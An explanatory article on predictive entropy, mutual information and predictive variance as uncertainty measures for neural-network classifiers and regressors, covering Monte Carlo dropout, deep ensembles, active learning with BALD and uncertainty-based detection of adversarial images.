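# Predictive entropy and predictive variance as uncertainty measures for classification and regression networks

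## Repeated predictions and the two kinds of uncertainty

Predictive entropy and predictive variance measure how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. Both are calculated from several predictions for the same input, each made with slightly different values of the network's parameters. Entropy measures how evenly the average of those predictions spreads over the possible answers. Variance, in its simplest form, measures how far the separate predictions scatter around their average. Engineers use these measures to decide, for example, which medical scans a doctor should check by hand.

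### What a network outputs

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Take one that labels photographs as cat or dog. For each photograph its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

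p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The p_k are all positive and sum to one. For instance, logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

A regression network predicts a quantity, such as the distance from a camera to the nearest object. The simplest kind outputs a single number, with no estimate of how far off it might be. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used networks that output a mean and a variance, which together describe a bell curve of likely outcomes. The training data doesn't need to include correct variances. The training loss gives an error less weight where the predicted variance is large, but it also includes a penalty that grows with the variance, so the network learns to predict a high variance only where its errors stay high. Kendall and Gal (2017),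 in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, explain this mechanism in detail.

A network can assign a label a softmax probability of 0.99 even when the label is far from certain. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, call it a common error to read such a probability as near-certainty, and they illustrate the problem with a sketch. A curve fits the training data inside a narrow interval and continues in the same direction far outside it. Softmax converts the extrapolated value into a probability of 1, although many other curves fit the same data and take different values there. The probability comes from a single setting of the weights, so it doesn't show what other, equally good settings would have produced.

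Training the network again with a different random seed is enough to find such settings. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained each model 100 times on simulated data and on a dataset of heart-attack patients, where the task was to predict death within 30 days. In one set of runs, they kept the training data fixed and varied only the starting weights and the order of the examples. Neural networks and logistic regression often scored about the same overall, but the networks' risk estimates for individual patients varied much more from run to run. Changing the seed alone could shift those estimates about as much as using a new sample of training data did.

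In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image set and architecture. Within each combination, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In 19 of the 20 combinations, none of the 50 networks differed significantly from the most accurate one in a statistical test. Yet the networks gave conflicting diagnoses on between 1.2% of images (blood cells, with one architecture) and 50% (breast ultrasound, with another). A hospital that deploys only one of the 50 networks cannot tell from its output which patients' images the networks disagree on. Running all 50 would identify those images, but not the ones that every network misclassified in the same way, and Lockfisch and colleagues found some of those too.

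### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayesian statistics offers a principled way to take the other settings into account. It treats the weights w as unknown quantities with a probability distribution of their own. A prior distribution p(w) describes them before training. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior distribution, p(w | D), which is proportional to p(D | w) p(w) and so favours the settings that fit the data well. The prediction for a new input x is the average of the predictions under all settings, with each setting weighted by its posterior probability:

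p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, regard this averaging as what distinguishes a Bayesian approach from one that uses a single setting of the weights. They expect it to help neural networks in particular, because many different solutions typically fit the training data.

For a network of any useful size nobody can compute the integral. It runs over every combination of values of all the weights, and the posterior has no formula that one could evaluate. Sampling gets around this. One draws T settings w₁, …, w_T from some approximation to the posterior, runs the input through the network once with each, and takes the plain average:

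p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_T)]

Each of these runs is a stochastic pass, meaning one prediction for an input made with one random draw of the weights. Averaging the passes gives a vector of class probabilities for a classifier and a predicted mean for a regression network. Most practitioners get the draws from one of two sources.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training examples too closely. At every training step the procedure picks a random subset of the network's units and sets their outputs to zero. Once training ends, the standard practice is to switch dropout off, scale the weights down to compensate, and make a single ordinary pass. Gal and Ghahramani left it on. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, goes as follows:

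1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. For a new input, draw a random mask that sets some units to zero, run the input through the units that remain, and record the output.
3. Repeat step 2 with a fresh mask each time, until there are T outputs.
4. Average the outputs, and keep the separate ones as well.

Dropout connects to the integral because silencing a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, which makes each random mask a random draw of the weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training, with dropout before every layer of weights, in effect fits the distribution of these draws to the posterior of a known probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. The fit minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The method is also practical because it leaves the trained network unchanged,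 so it works on networks already trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that 10 already gave a reasonable estimate.

One of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments shows what the extra passes add. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits, then ran 100 passes on each of twelve pictures of a 1, each rotated a little further than the last. The predicted digit was 1 for the first five pictures, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. On the first picture, the outputs for 1 stayed well above those for the other digits across the passes. In the middle of the series, the softmax probability of the top class could be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on the dropout mask, so a single pass might have given a very confident 5. Gal and Ghahramani thought a system should refer such a picture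 to a person.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took a blunter route and trained several networks. The steps for a deep ensemble are these:

1. Choose the number of networks, M. They recommended 5 as a default.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each one separately on the whole training set, in its own random order. The training penalty should be one that is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the true ones; the usual penalty for softmax classifiers qualifies.
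4. Run a new input through all M networks and average the outputs with equal weight.

They also trained on slightly perturbed copies of the examples, a step they considered optional. Random starts and shuffling made the networks differ enough without giving each one different training data. Bagging, an older technique that gives each model its own random resample of the data, made the results worse in their experiments. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Averaging the networks' predictions also improved accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, and then only to 18.7% with ten.

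Researchers disagree about whether the members of such an ensemble are draws from a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and gradually converges on it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is true. Wilson and Izmailov nevertheless regard deep ensembles as an effective approximation to the Bayesian average. Entropy and variance are calculated the same way under either view, because the formulas require only a list of outputs, and each ensemble member's output serves as one stochastic pass.

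Dropout needs only one training run, while an ensemble needs M. This is the main reason to use dropout despite its weaknesses, which include a strong dependence on the dropout rate. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce that dependence in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*. Both methods are still used. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) includes dropout as an ensemble that requires less computation, and treats its passes exactly like separately trained members.

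### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give an example of each in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Before a coin toss, even the best possible model can give only probabilities. Someone who does not know whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may be just as unsure, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

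*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) uses two photographs, one for each kind of uncertainty, to show why the cause matters. In the first, something blocks the view of the object. The picture does not contain the information needed to label it, and a human expert could do no better than the network, so the remedy is to take another picture. The second photograph is clear but shows a kind of object absent from the training data. For the cat-and-dog classifier, this might be a hairless sphynx cat, if all the cats in the training set had fur. Another picture of the same animal would help little, but a person could label it at once, and a better model might too.

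The distinction also guides the collection of training data. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) point out in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* that someone choosing new examples to label should pick them where epistemic uncertainty is high, since labels gathered where the data are merely noisy do little to improve the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may make no difference when a system has to answer immediately. The distinction is useful when the system has another option, such as waiting or asking someone.

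Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given input. A second photograph resolves the blocked view by changing the input, but the uncertainty given the first photograph alone remains the same. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. The outcome looks highly random, but much of that randomness disappears once the model also receives the location. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on what information the model gets, and researchers dispute how cleanly any measure can separate them.

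In the integral above, the factor p(y | x, w) represents the aleatoric uncertainty, because a single setting of the weights can assign equal probabilities to two classes. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The factor p(w | D) represents the epistemic uncertainty. With little relevant data, this posterior is broad, and different draws of the weights can lead to very different predictions.

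Averaging predictions merges aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability α. If the coin is known to be fair, α is 1/2 and so is the predicted probability of heads. If nothing is known about the coin and every α between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the predicted probability is the average over α, which is also 1/2. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's words, the epistemic uncertainty has been "averaged out".

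### Three inputs

The same thing happens with a few passes through a classifier. The table lists three photographs, A, B and C, with four stochastic passes each. Each entry gives the probability of cat, then dog.

| Input | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 |
| B | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
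| C | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

Input A is an ordinary picture of a cat. Input B is the blocked view, for which every draw of the weights gives cat a probability of 0.5. Input C is the sphynx, for which each pass is almost certain, but half the passes contradict the other half. Its average probability of cat is (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.5, the same as for B. Heiss and colleagues compare these two situations to a patient who consults several doctors. The doctors may all say that they cannot make a diagnosis, as with B, or they may each make a firm diagnosis but disagree, as with C.

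The numbers are idealised. Malinin and colleagues draw the same three patterns as the desired behaviour of an ensemble, but a real network may well give four confident and identical answers for the sphynx. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes such patterns by how close the average lies to certainty and, separately, by how tightly the passes cluster around it. Inputs B and C differ only in how tightly the passes cluster, so any measure computed from the averaged class probabilities alone must give them the same value. Telling them apart requires the separate passes. Engineers often save computing time by training a single network to imitate the average of an ensemble, but as Malinin and colleagues note, this loses the record of how much the members disagreed.

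## Predictive entropy of averaged class probabilities

Predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the averaged class probabilities. It is therefore the same for input B, the blocked view, as for input C, the sphynx. A further calculation on the separate passes splits this entropy into noise in the data and disagreement between the passes.

### Shannon entropy

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He wanted a number for how uncertain someone is about an outcome when they know only the probabilities of the possible outcomes, p₁, …, p_K. The number should vary continuously with the probabilities, and among equally likely outcomes it should grow with the number of outcomes. It should also come out the same whether a choice happens in one step or in stages. Shannon proved that only one formula meets these requirements,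 apart from the choice of unit:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

A term with p_k = 0 counts as zero. The quantity −ln p_k measures surprise, since it is large for unlikely outcomes and small for likely ones, and H is the average surprise. Input A has probabilities of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog", so the surprise is 0.02 for "cat" and 3.91 for "dog". Weighting each surprise by its probability and adding the results gives an entropy of 0.098.

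Shannon illustrated the requirement about stages with an example of three outcomes, whose probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 give an entropy of 1.011. The same choice can be made in two stages, starting with a fair coin toss between the first outcome and the other two. If the toss selects the other two, a second choice picks between them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The toss has an entropy of 0.693. The second choice happens half the time, so it adds half its entropy, 0.318, for the same total. Predictive entropy splits into two parts in the same way, with the choice of a pass as the first stage and the choice of a class as the second.

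Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Unlike the entropy of a continuous quantity, the entropy of class probabilities is never negative. It is zero only when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, ln K nats, when all K classes are equally likely. The maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand, so an entropy of 0.6 nats is close to complete uncertainty for a cat-and-dog classifier but fairly low for one with a thousand classes. Dividing the entropy by ln K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 for any number of classes.

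The maximum can also show which unit a publication uses. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) reports entropies for individual pixels in breast scans, which a network sorts into two classes. The highest is 0.693, which is ln 2, so the values must be in nats, although the text labels one average as bits. The mean over all pixels was only 0.009 with ten dropout passes, because the network was nearly certain about most of them. A scan's average can therefore be tiny even when some pixels are at the maximum.

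### From the passes to one number

The calculation of predictive entropy takes three steps:

1. Run the input through the network T times and keep the T vectors of class probabilities.
2. Average the vectors class by class.
3. Take the Shannon entropy of the average.

Predictive entropy depends on all the averaged class probabilities, not just the highest. With three classes, the averages (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top probability but entropies of 0.693 and 1.040 nats. The second is higher because the remaining probability is spread over two classes instead of one.

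Predictive entropy is easily confused with the entropy of a single deterministic pass, made with dropout switched off. If that pass matched any one of the four passes for the sphynx, its entropy would be 0.056 nats, and the picture would look easy to classify.

Reversing steps 2 and 3 gives the expected entropy, which is the average of the entropies of the separate passes. Each pass for the sphynx has an entropy of 0.056, so the expected entropy is also 0.056, while the predictive entropy is 0.693. Expected entropy is high only if individual passes spread their probability across several classes. Since each pass holds the weights fixed, expected entropy serves as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

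### Expected entropy plus mutual information

Write q_t for the vector of class probabilities from pass t, and q̄ for the average over all T passes. The mutual information I is the difference between the two entropies:

I = H(q̄) − (1/T) [H(q₁) + … + H(q_T)]

Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2018), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues treated predictive entropy as the total uncertainty, expected entropy as its aleatoric part and mutual information as its epistemic part.

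The epistemic part can never be negative. Entropy adds up one term per class, f(p) = −p ln p. The second derivative of f is −1/p, which is negative for every positive p, so the curve bends downwards throughout; mathematicians call such a function concave. Jensen's inequality states that a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function's values. For class k this means

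f(q̄_k) ≥ (1/T) [f(q_1k) + … + f(q_Tk)]

Summing over the classes gives H(q̄) on the left and the expected entropy on the right. The mutual information is the left side minus the right, so it is zero if every pass gives the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

The entropy of the averaged probabilities is never less than the average entropy of the passes, but it can be less than the entropy of a single pass. Suppose one pass gives (0.5, 0.5) and another gives (1, 0). Their average is (0.75, 0.25), which has an entropy of 0.562 nats, less than the first pass's 0.693. It is still greater than the expected entropy over the two passes, which is 0.347 nats, and the mutual information is 0.216 nats.

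A rearrangement shows what the difference measures. Because q̄_k is the mean of the q_tk, the formula for I becomes

I = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_k q_tk ln(q_tk / q̄_k)

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of pass t from the average, so mutual information is the typical distance between a pass and the average. For each of the sphynx's passes the sum is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.637. The three photographs compare as follows, in nats:

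| Input | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
| B, blocked view | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| C, sphynx | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. It separates A from the other two but cannot tell B from C, which call for different remedies.

Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculated predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information for two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing. They used 50 dropout passes per picture. For the larger network, H-CNN VGG16, predictive entropy and expected entropy had nearly the same distribution over the test pictures, and mutual information was low. The smaller network, GoogLeNet, had higher values of all three. Both networks tended to have higher predictive entropy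 on pictures they misclassified, and the difference was larger for H-CNN VGG16.

Ruijs and colleagues did not consider H-CNN VGG16's low mutual information a good sign. The network was more accurate than GoogLeNet (92.5% against 88.7%), but it had overfitted. Its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for GoogLeNet, and its passes hardly varied even on ambiguous pictures. Low mutual information means only that the passes agree. They may agree because the training data left little uncertainty about the answer, or because dropout changed the network too little to reveal its uncertainty.

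### What a label would reveal about the weights

The name "mutual information" comes from information theory, where it stands for how much one unknown quantity reveals about another. Here the two unknowns are the label of an input and the weights of the network. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this connection to decide which examples to label. In active learning, a learner has many unlabelled examples and a limited budget for labels, so it picks the examples that should teach it most. Houlsby and colleagues looked for the input x whose label y would, on average, reduce the entropy of the parameters w the most:

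expected gain = H(w) − H(w | y)

Here H(w | y) is the entropy that remains once the label is known, averaged over the possible labels. Calculating the gain in this form is impractical for most models. The learner would have to update the posterior for every pair of candidate and label, which means 20,000 updates for 10,000 photographs and two classes. Estimating the entropy of a distribution over a huge number of parameters is also difficult.

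The way out is Shannon's rule about stages. The joint uncertainty about w and y is the same whichever of them one learns first:

H(w) + H(y | w) = H(y) + H(w | y)

Rearranging gives H(w) − H(w | y) = H(y) − H(y | w). The left side is the expected gain. The right side is the predictive entropy H(y) minus the expected entropy H(y | w), so the gain equals the mutual information. The learner can estimate it from a few passes without retraining. Houlsby and colleagues named this criterion Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks the input on which plausible parameter settings disagree most.

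The two sides match for the sphynx. Suppose the four passes came from the only four possible settings of the weights, all equally probable. The entropy of the weights is then ln 4, or 1.386 nats. If a person labels the picture "cat", Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each setting by the probability that setting gave to "cat", then rescales the results to sum to one. The two settings that favoured "cat" end up with 0.495 each and the other two with 0.005 each. The entropy of the weights falls to 0.749 nats, and the drop of 0.637 nats equals the mutual information in the table. The label "dog" would produce the same drop. For the blocked view, every setting gave both labels a probability of 0.5, so either label leaves the four settings as probable as before.

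If examples were chosen by predictive entropy alone, the two pictures would rank equally. Houlsby and colleagues compared selection by entropy with BALD using Gaussian process classifiers, which are Bayesian models but not neural networks. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between the classes, entropy did poorly because it doesn't account for the noise. Without noise, the two criteria are equivalent. Entropy did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Subtracting the expected entropy therefore helps mainly where labels are noisy or ambiguous.

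Depeweg and colleagues found a similar pattern with regression networks. They ran 150 rounds of data collection on each of three toy problems. Mutual information led to better final predictions than entropy on two problems. On the third, the two measures rose and fell together across the inputs, and the results were about equal.

BALD is now common with neural networks. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies it to images of galaxies, calls a galaxy informative for the model if its mutual information is high. Retraining a deep network after each new label takes too long, so in practice users label the top-scoring examples in one batch, as *BatchBALD* (2019) explains. This amounts to scoring the batch by the sum of its examples' separate scores. The sum ignores overlap between examples, so two almost identical photographs of the same sphynx both count in full, although the second label would add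 little to the first.

Another objection, raised in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), is that information about the parameters, which BALD targets, need not improve the predictions that the user cares about. A label may reduce uncertainty about the weights in a way that affects predictions only for inputs the system will never receive. BALD cannot detect this because its score does not depend on which inputs will come up later.

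### Blended digits

Smith and Gal gave an early demonstration, using images, of how predictive entropy differs from mutual information. They took pairs of handwritten digits from different classes of the MNIST dataset and blended each pair in two ways. The first was to mix the images pixel by pixel, which produces something like a double exposure. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers (its position in a "latent space") and reconstructs the image from that list. Mixing the lists for two digits and reconstructing the result tends to give a plausible handwritten shape that could be either digit.

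A classifier with dropout then processed both series of blends from one digit to the other. Entropy rose in the middle of each series, where the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent-space series but peaked clearly along the pixel series. Smith and Gal found the same difference with halfway blends of 3,000 pairs. They argued that latent-space blends are ambiguous but still resemble the training digits, so the dropout passes give similar, uncertain predictions. Pixel blends look like double exposures, which resemble nothing in the training set, so the predictions differ from pass to pass.

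Smith and Gal also mapped predictive entropy and mutual information over a two-dimensional latent space in which each point corresponds to an image. Near the training digits, entropy was high and mutual information low along the borders between classes, as expected. Farther away, the map had gaps. In some regions entropy was high but mutual information was low, and in others the network was confident about meaningless images, classifying one scrawl as a 2 with high confidence. Mutual information cannot flag these confident errors. It equals predictive entropy minus expected entropy, which is never negative, so it must be low whenever predictive entropy is low. Smith and Gal attributed the gaps to dropout exploring only the area around one solution, and a small ensemble of dropout networks closed some of them.

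### Altered photographs

Smith and Gal's main interest was in adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. If such images lie outside the range of natural ones, the passes should disagree about them, and a high uncertainty score could expose them. Earlier studies had tried this with expected entropy, mutual information or variance, but had mostly overlooked how much depends on the choice. (Smith and Gal also derived an approximate link between the last two.)

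The test used ResNet, a large image classifier, on photographs of cats and dogs. The network had dropout only in its newly trained final part. Three attack methods produced the altered images. The images counted as unaltered were test photographs, some with random noise added. The table gives each score's AUROC for attacks at the weaker of two strengths. AUROC is the probability that a random altered image scores higher than a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

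| Attack | Entropy, one pass without dropout | Predictive entropy, 20 passes | Mutual information, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum Iterative Method | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Fast Gradient Method | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |

Mutual information had some success in detecting images altered by the two iterative attacks, which change the image in many small steps. Neither mutual information nor predictive entropy was far from chance on the Fast Gradient Method, which takes a single step. That attack changed the predicted label of only 56% of the images, compared with about 90% for the others, and Smith and Gal suspected that this was connected to the poor detection results.

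The entropy scores for the iterative attacks are far worse than guessing. A value of 0.071 means that the altered image had the higher entropy in only 7% of pairs. Smith and Gal give two reasons for this. An attack raises the probability of a wrong class until it dominates, which makes the entropy low, and many of the unaltered photographs seemed to be ambiguous for the network and so had high entropy.

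Predictive entropy can rank an ordinary but unclear photograph as more uncertain than an altered image, while mutual information ranks them in the opposite order. In an invented example, four passes give the altered image probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.8 for the wrong class, so its predictive entropy is 0.220 nats and its mutual information is 0.053 nats. All four passes give the unclear photograph probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so its entropy is 0.673 nats and its mutual information is zero.

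Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, traced the success of mutual information to errors in the code. The program let information about the test batch leak into the predictions, cropped the noisy images wrongly and applied softmax twice. These errors gave the noisy photographs low uncertainty and both the clean and the altered ones high uncertainty, which made detection look better than it was. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. The AUROC values in the table are therefore not evidence that mutual information can detect adversarial images. Feng and colleagues did not re-examine the blended digits.

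Feng and colleagues tried several other ways of drawing the weights, including a slow method that approximates the posterior much more closely than dropout does. Iterative attacks still defeated detection by predictive entropy. Attacks designed only to cause a wrong label often also pushed the entropy below that of clean images, as expected from Smith and Gal's explanation. Feng and colleagues then added a second stage to the attack. After the network misclassifies the image, this stage keeps altering it to lower the entropy directly.

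## Variance of class probabilities across passes

The variance of a class's probability across passes, like mutual information, is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It measures disagreement between passes by how far their probabilities for the class lie from the average, which is more direct than taking the difference of two entropies, as mutual information does.

### One variance for each class

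The calculation starts from the same T vectors of class probabilities as predictive entropy, and from the same average, q̄. For each class k, subtract q̄_k from each of the T probabilities, square the differences, and average the squares:

Var(p_k) = (1/T) [(q_1k − q̄_k)² + … + (q_Tk − q̄_k)²]

For the sphynx (input C), every pass gives "cat" a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. Both are 0.49 from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.49² = 0.2401. "Dog" has the same variance because the two probabilities sum to 1. The variance is zero when all passes agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the passes give a class probability 1 and the other half give it 0.

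Some programs divide by T − 1 instead of T in the last step, the usual correction when estimating a variance from a sample. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) does this with 30 passes, which raises the result by only about 3%. With the sphynx's four passes, dividing by T − 1 would give 0.32, which is above the maximum. Dividing by T also makes the parts of the total variance add up exactly.

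### From many variances to one number

A classifier with K classes has K variances for every input, but users usually want a single score. They can use the variance of the predicted class, or the mean, sum, or maximum of all K variances. These choices can rank the same inputs differently.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox. On picture D, all four passes give "cat" a probability of 0.6, but two give the remaining 0.4 to "dog" and two give it to "fox". On picture E, two passes give (0.82, 0.09, 0.09) and two give (0.38, 0.31, 0.31). The average is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for both pictures, so they have the same predictive entropy.

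| Reduction | Picture D | Picture E |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 0 | 0.0484 |
| Mean over classes | 0.0267 | 0.0242 |
| Sum over classes | 0.0800 | 0.0726 |
| Largest | 0.0400 | 0.0484 |

The mean and the sum rank D as more uncertain than E, while the other two rank E as more uncertain. The variance of the predicted class is zero for D because the passes disagree only about which other animal the picture might show. Zero is the right value for someone who only wants to know whether the picture shows a cat, but not for someone who also cares about the difference between a dog and a fox.

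The mean is the sum divided by K, so both rank inputs the same way for a given classifier. But the mean also depends on the number of classes. When the passes are split between two classes, as they are for the sphynx, the sum is 0.48 whether the classifier has two classes or a thousand, while the mean falls from 0.24 to 0.0005. A threshold chosen for the mean on one classifier may therefore be useless for a classifier with a different number of classes.

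Toure and Stephens tested several ways of combining the class variances into one score, using a network that sorted photographs of the retina into four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of them serious enough to require treatment. In one comparison, the network graded only the 80% of photographs with the lowest scores. Of the graded photographs that required treatment, it put 34.1% into a grade that does not require it when the score was the sum of all four classes' variances. The figure rose to 37.9% with the larger of the two serious grades' variances, and to 40.9% with the sum of those two. Toure and Stephens attribute the worse results from using only the serious grades to the low probabilities that the network usually gave them, since variance shrinks near probabilities of 0 and 1.

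### The variance of a label

Between-pass variance leaves out the uncertainty within each pass. To measure total uncertainty with variance, one would need the variance of the label itself, but a label such as "cat" is not a number. If the classes are numbered, the variance depends on the numbering. With cat = 1, dog = 2 and fox = 3, an even chance of cat or dog has a variance of 0.25 and an even chance of cat or fox has a variance of 1, although both are equally uncertain. Entropy avoids this problem because it depends only on the probabilities.

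A one-hot code replaces the class label with K variables, one for each class. Y_k is 1 if the input belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, so if "dog" is the second of three classes, its label becomes (0, 1, 0). Each Y_k is a number, so it has a variance, which doesn't depend on the order of the classes.

Within a single pass, Y_k is 1 with probability p_k, so its mean is p_k. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the mean of Y_k² is also p_k, and the variance is p_k − p_k², or p_k(1 − p_k). The law of total variance then combines the passes. It states that the variance of a quantity across several groups is the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the groups' means. With each pass as a group, this gives

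Var(Y_k) = E[p_k(1 − p_k)] + Var(p_k)

where E is the average over passes. The left side is the total predictive variance for class k. On the right, the first term is the within-pass variance, which serves as the aleatoric part, and the second is the between-pass variance, the epistemic part.

Writing out the right side shows what the total depends on. The first term is q̄_k minus the average of p_k², and the second is the average of p_k² minus q̄_k². The averages of p_k² cancel, which leaves q̄_k(1 − q̄_k). Summing over the classes gives

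total = 1 − (q̄₁² + … + q̄_K²)

Statisticians call this quantity the Gini impurity. It is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the averaged class probabilities differ. It ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to 1 − 1/K, when all K classes are equally likely. The maximum is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten.

The table gives the values for the three photographs, summed over both classes.

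| Input | Total | Within-pass | Between-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | 0.0392 | 0.0392 | 0 |
| B, blocked view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, sphynx | 0.5 | 0.0198 | 0.4802 |

The pattern is the same as with predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information.

Won, Paik and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification using Bayesian neural networks in classification*, extended the calculation to pairs of classes and applied it to medical images, including scans of strokes. Other researchers usually credit the estimator to Yongchan Kwon, another member of the team. It consists of two K × K tables of numbers, or matrices:

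aleatoric: (1/T) Σ_t [diag(q_t) − q_t q_tᵀ]

epistemic: (1/T) Σ_t (q_t − q̄)(q_t − q̄)ᵀ

Here q_t is the column of class probabilities from pass t, and q_tᵀ is the same list as a row. A column times a row gives a matrix with one entry for every pair of classes, and diag(q_t) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonals of the two matrices hold the within-pass and between-pass variances of the individual classes, and the other entries are the covariances between classes. For picture D, the epistemic entry for dog and fox is −0.04, because one probability rises when the other falls, and both entries that pair cat with another class are zero. The matrix therefore shows which two classes the passes confuse, which the separate variances can only suggest. Both matrices are computed from the ordinary class probabilities, so the network needs no extra outputs.

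### Two meanings of "predictive variance"

Authors use "predictive variance", or just "variance", for different quantities in this calculation. *UDF-GMA* (Luo, Gooya and Ho, 2025) uses it for the between-pass variance. Its network analyses videos of newborn infants to detect a pattern of movement that can indicate a problem in brain development. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of that class's probability across dropout passes. *Federated Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fischer, Orescanin and colleagues, 2024) uses variance to measure total uncertainty and splits it with Kwon's estimator.

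In their work on regression, Kendall and Gal use "predictive variance" both for the noise plus the spread between passes and for the variance that a single pass outputs. Some authors also treat the spread of predictions as the total uncertainty. Tynes and colleagues did this for predictions of molecular properties, without splitting the total, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) mentions.

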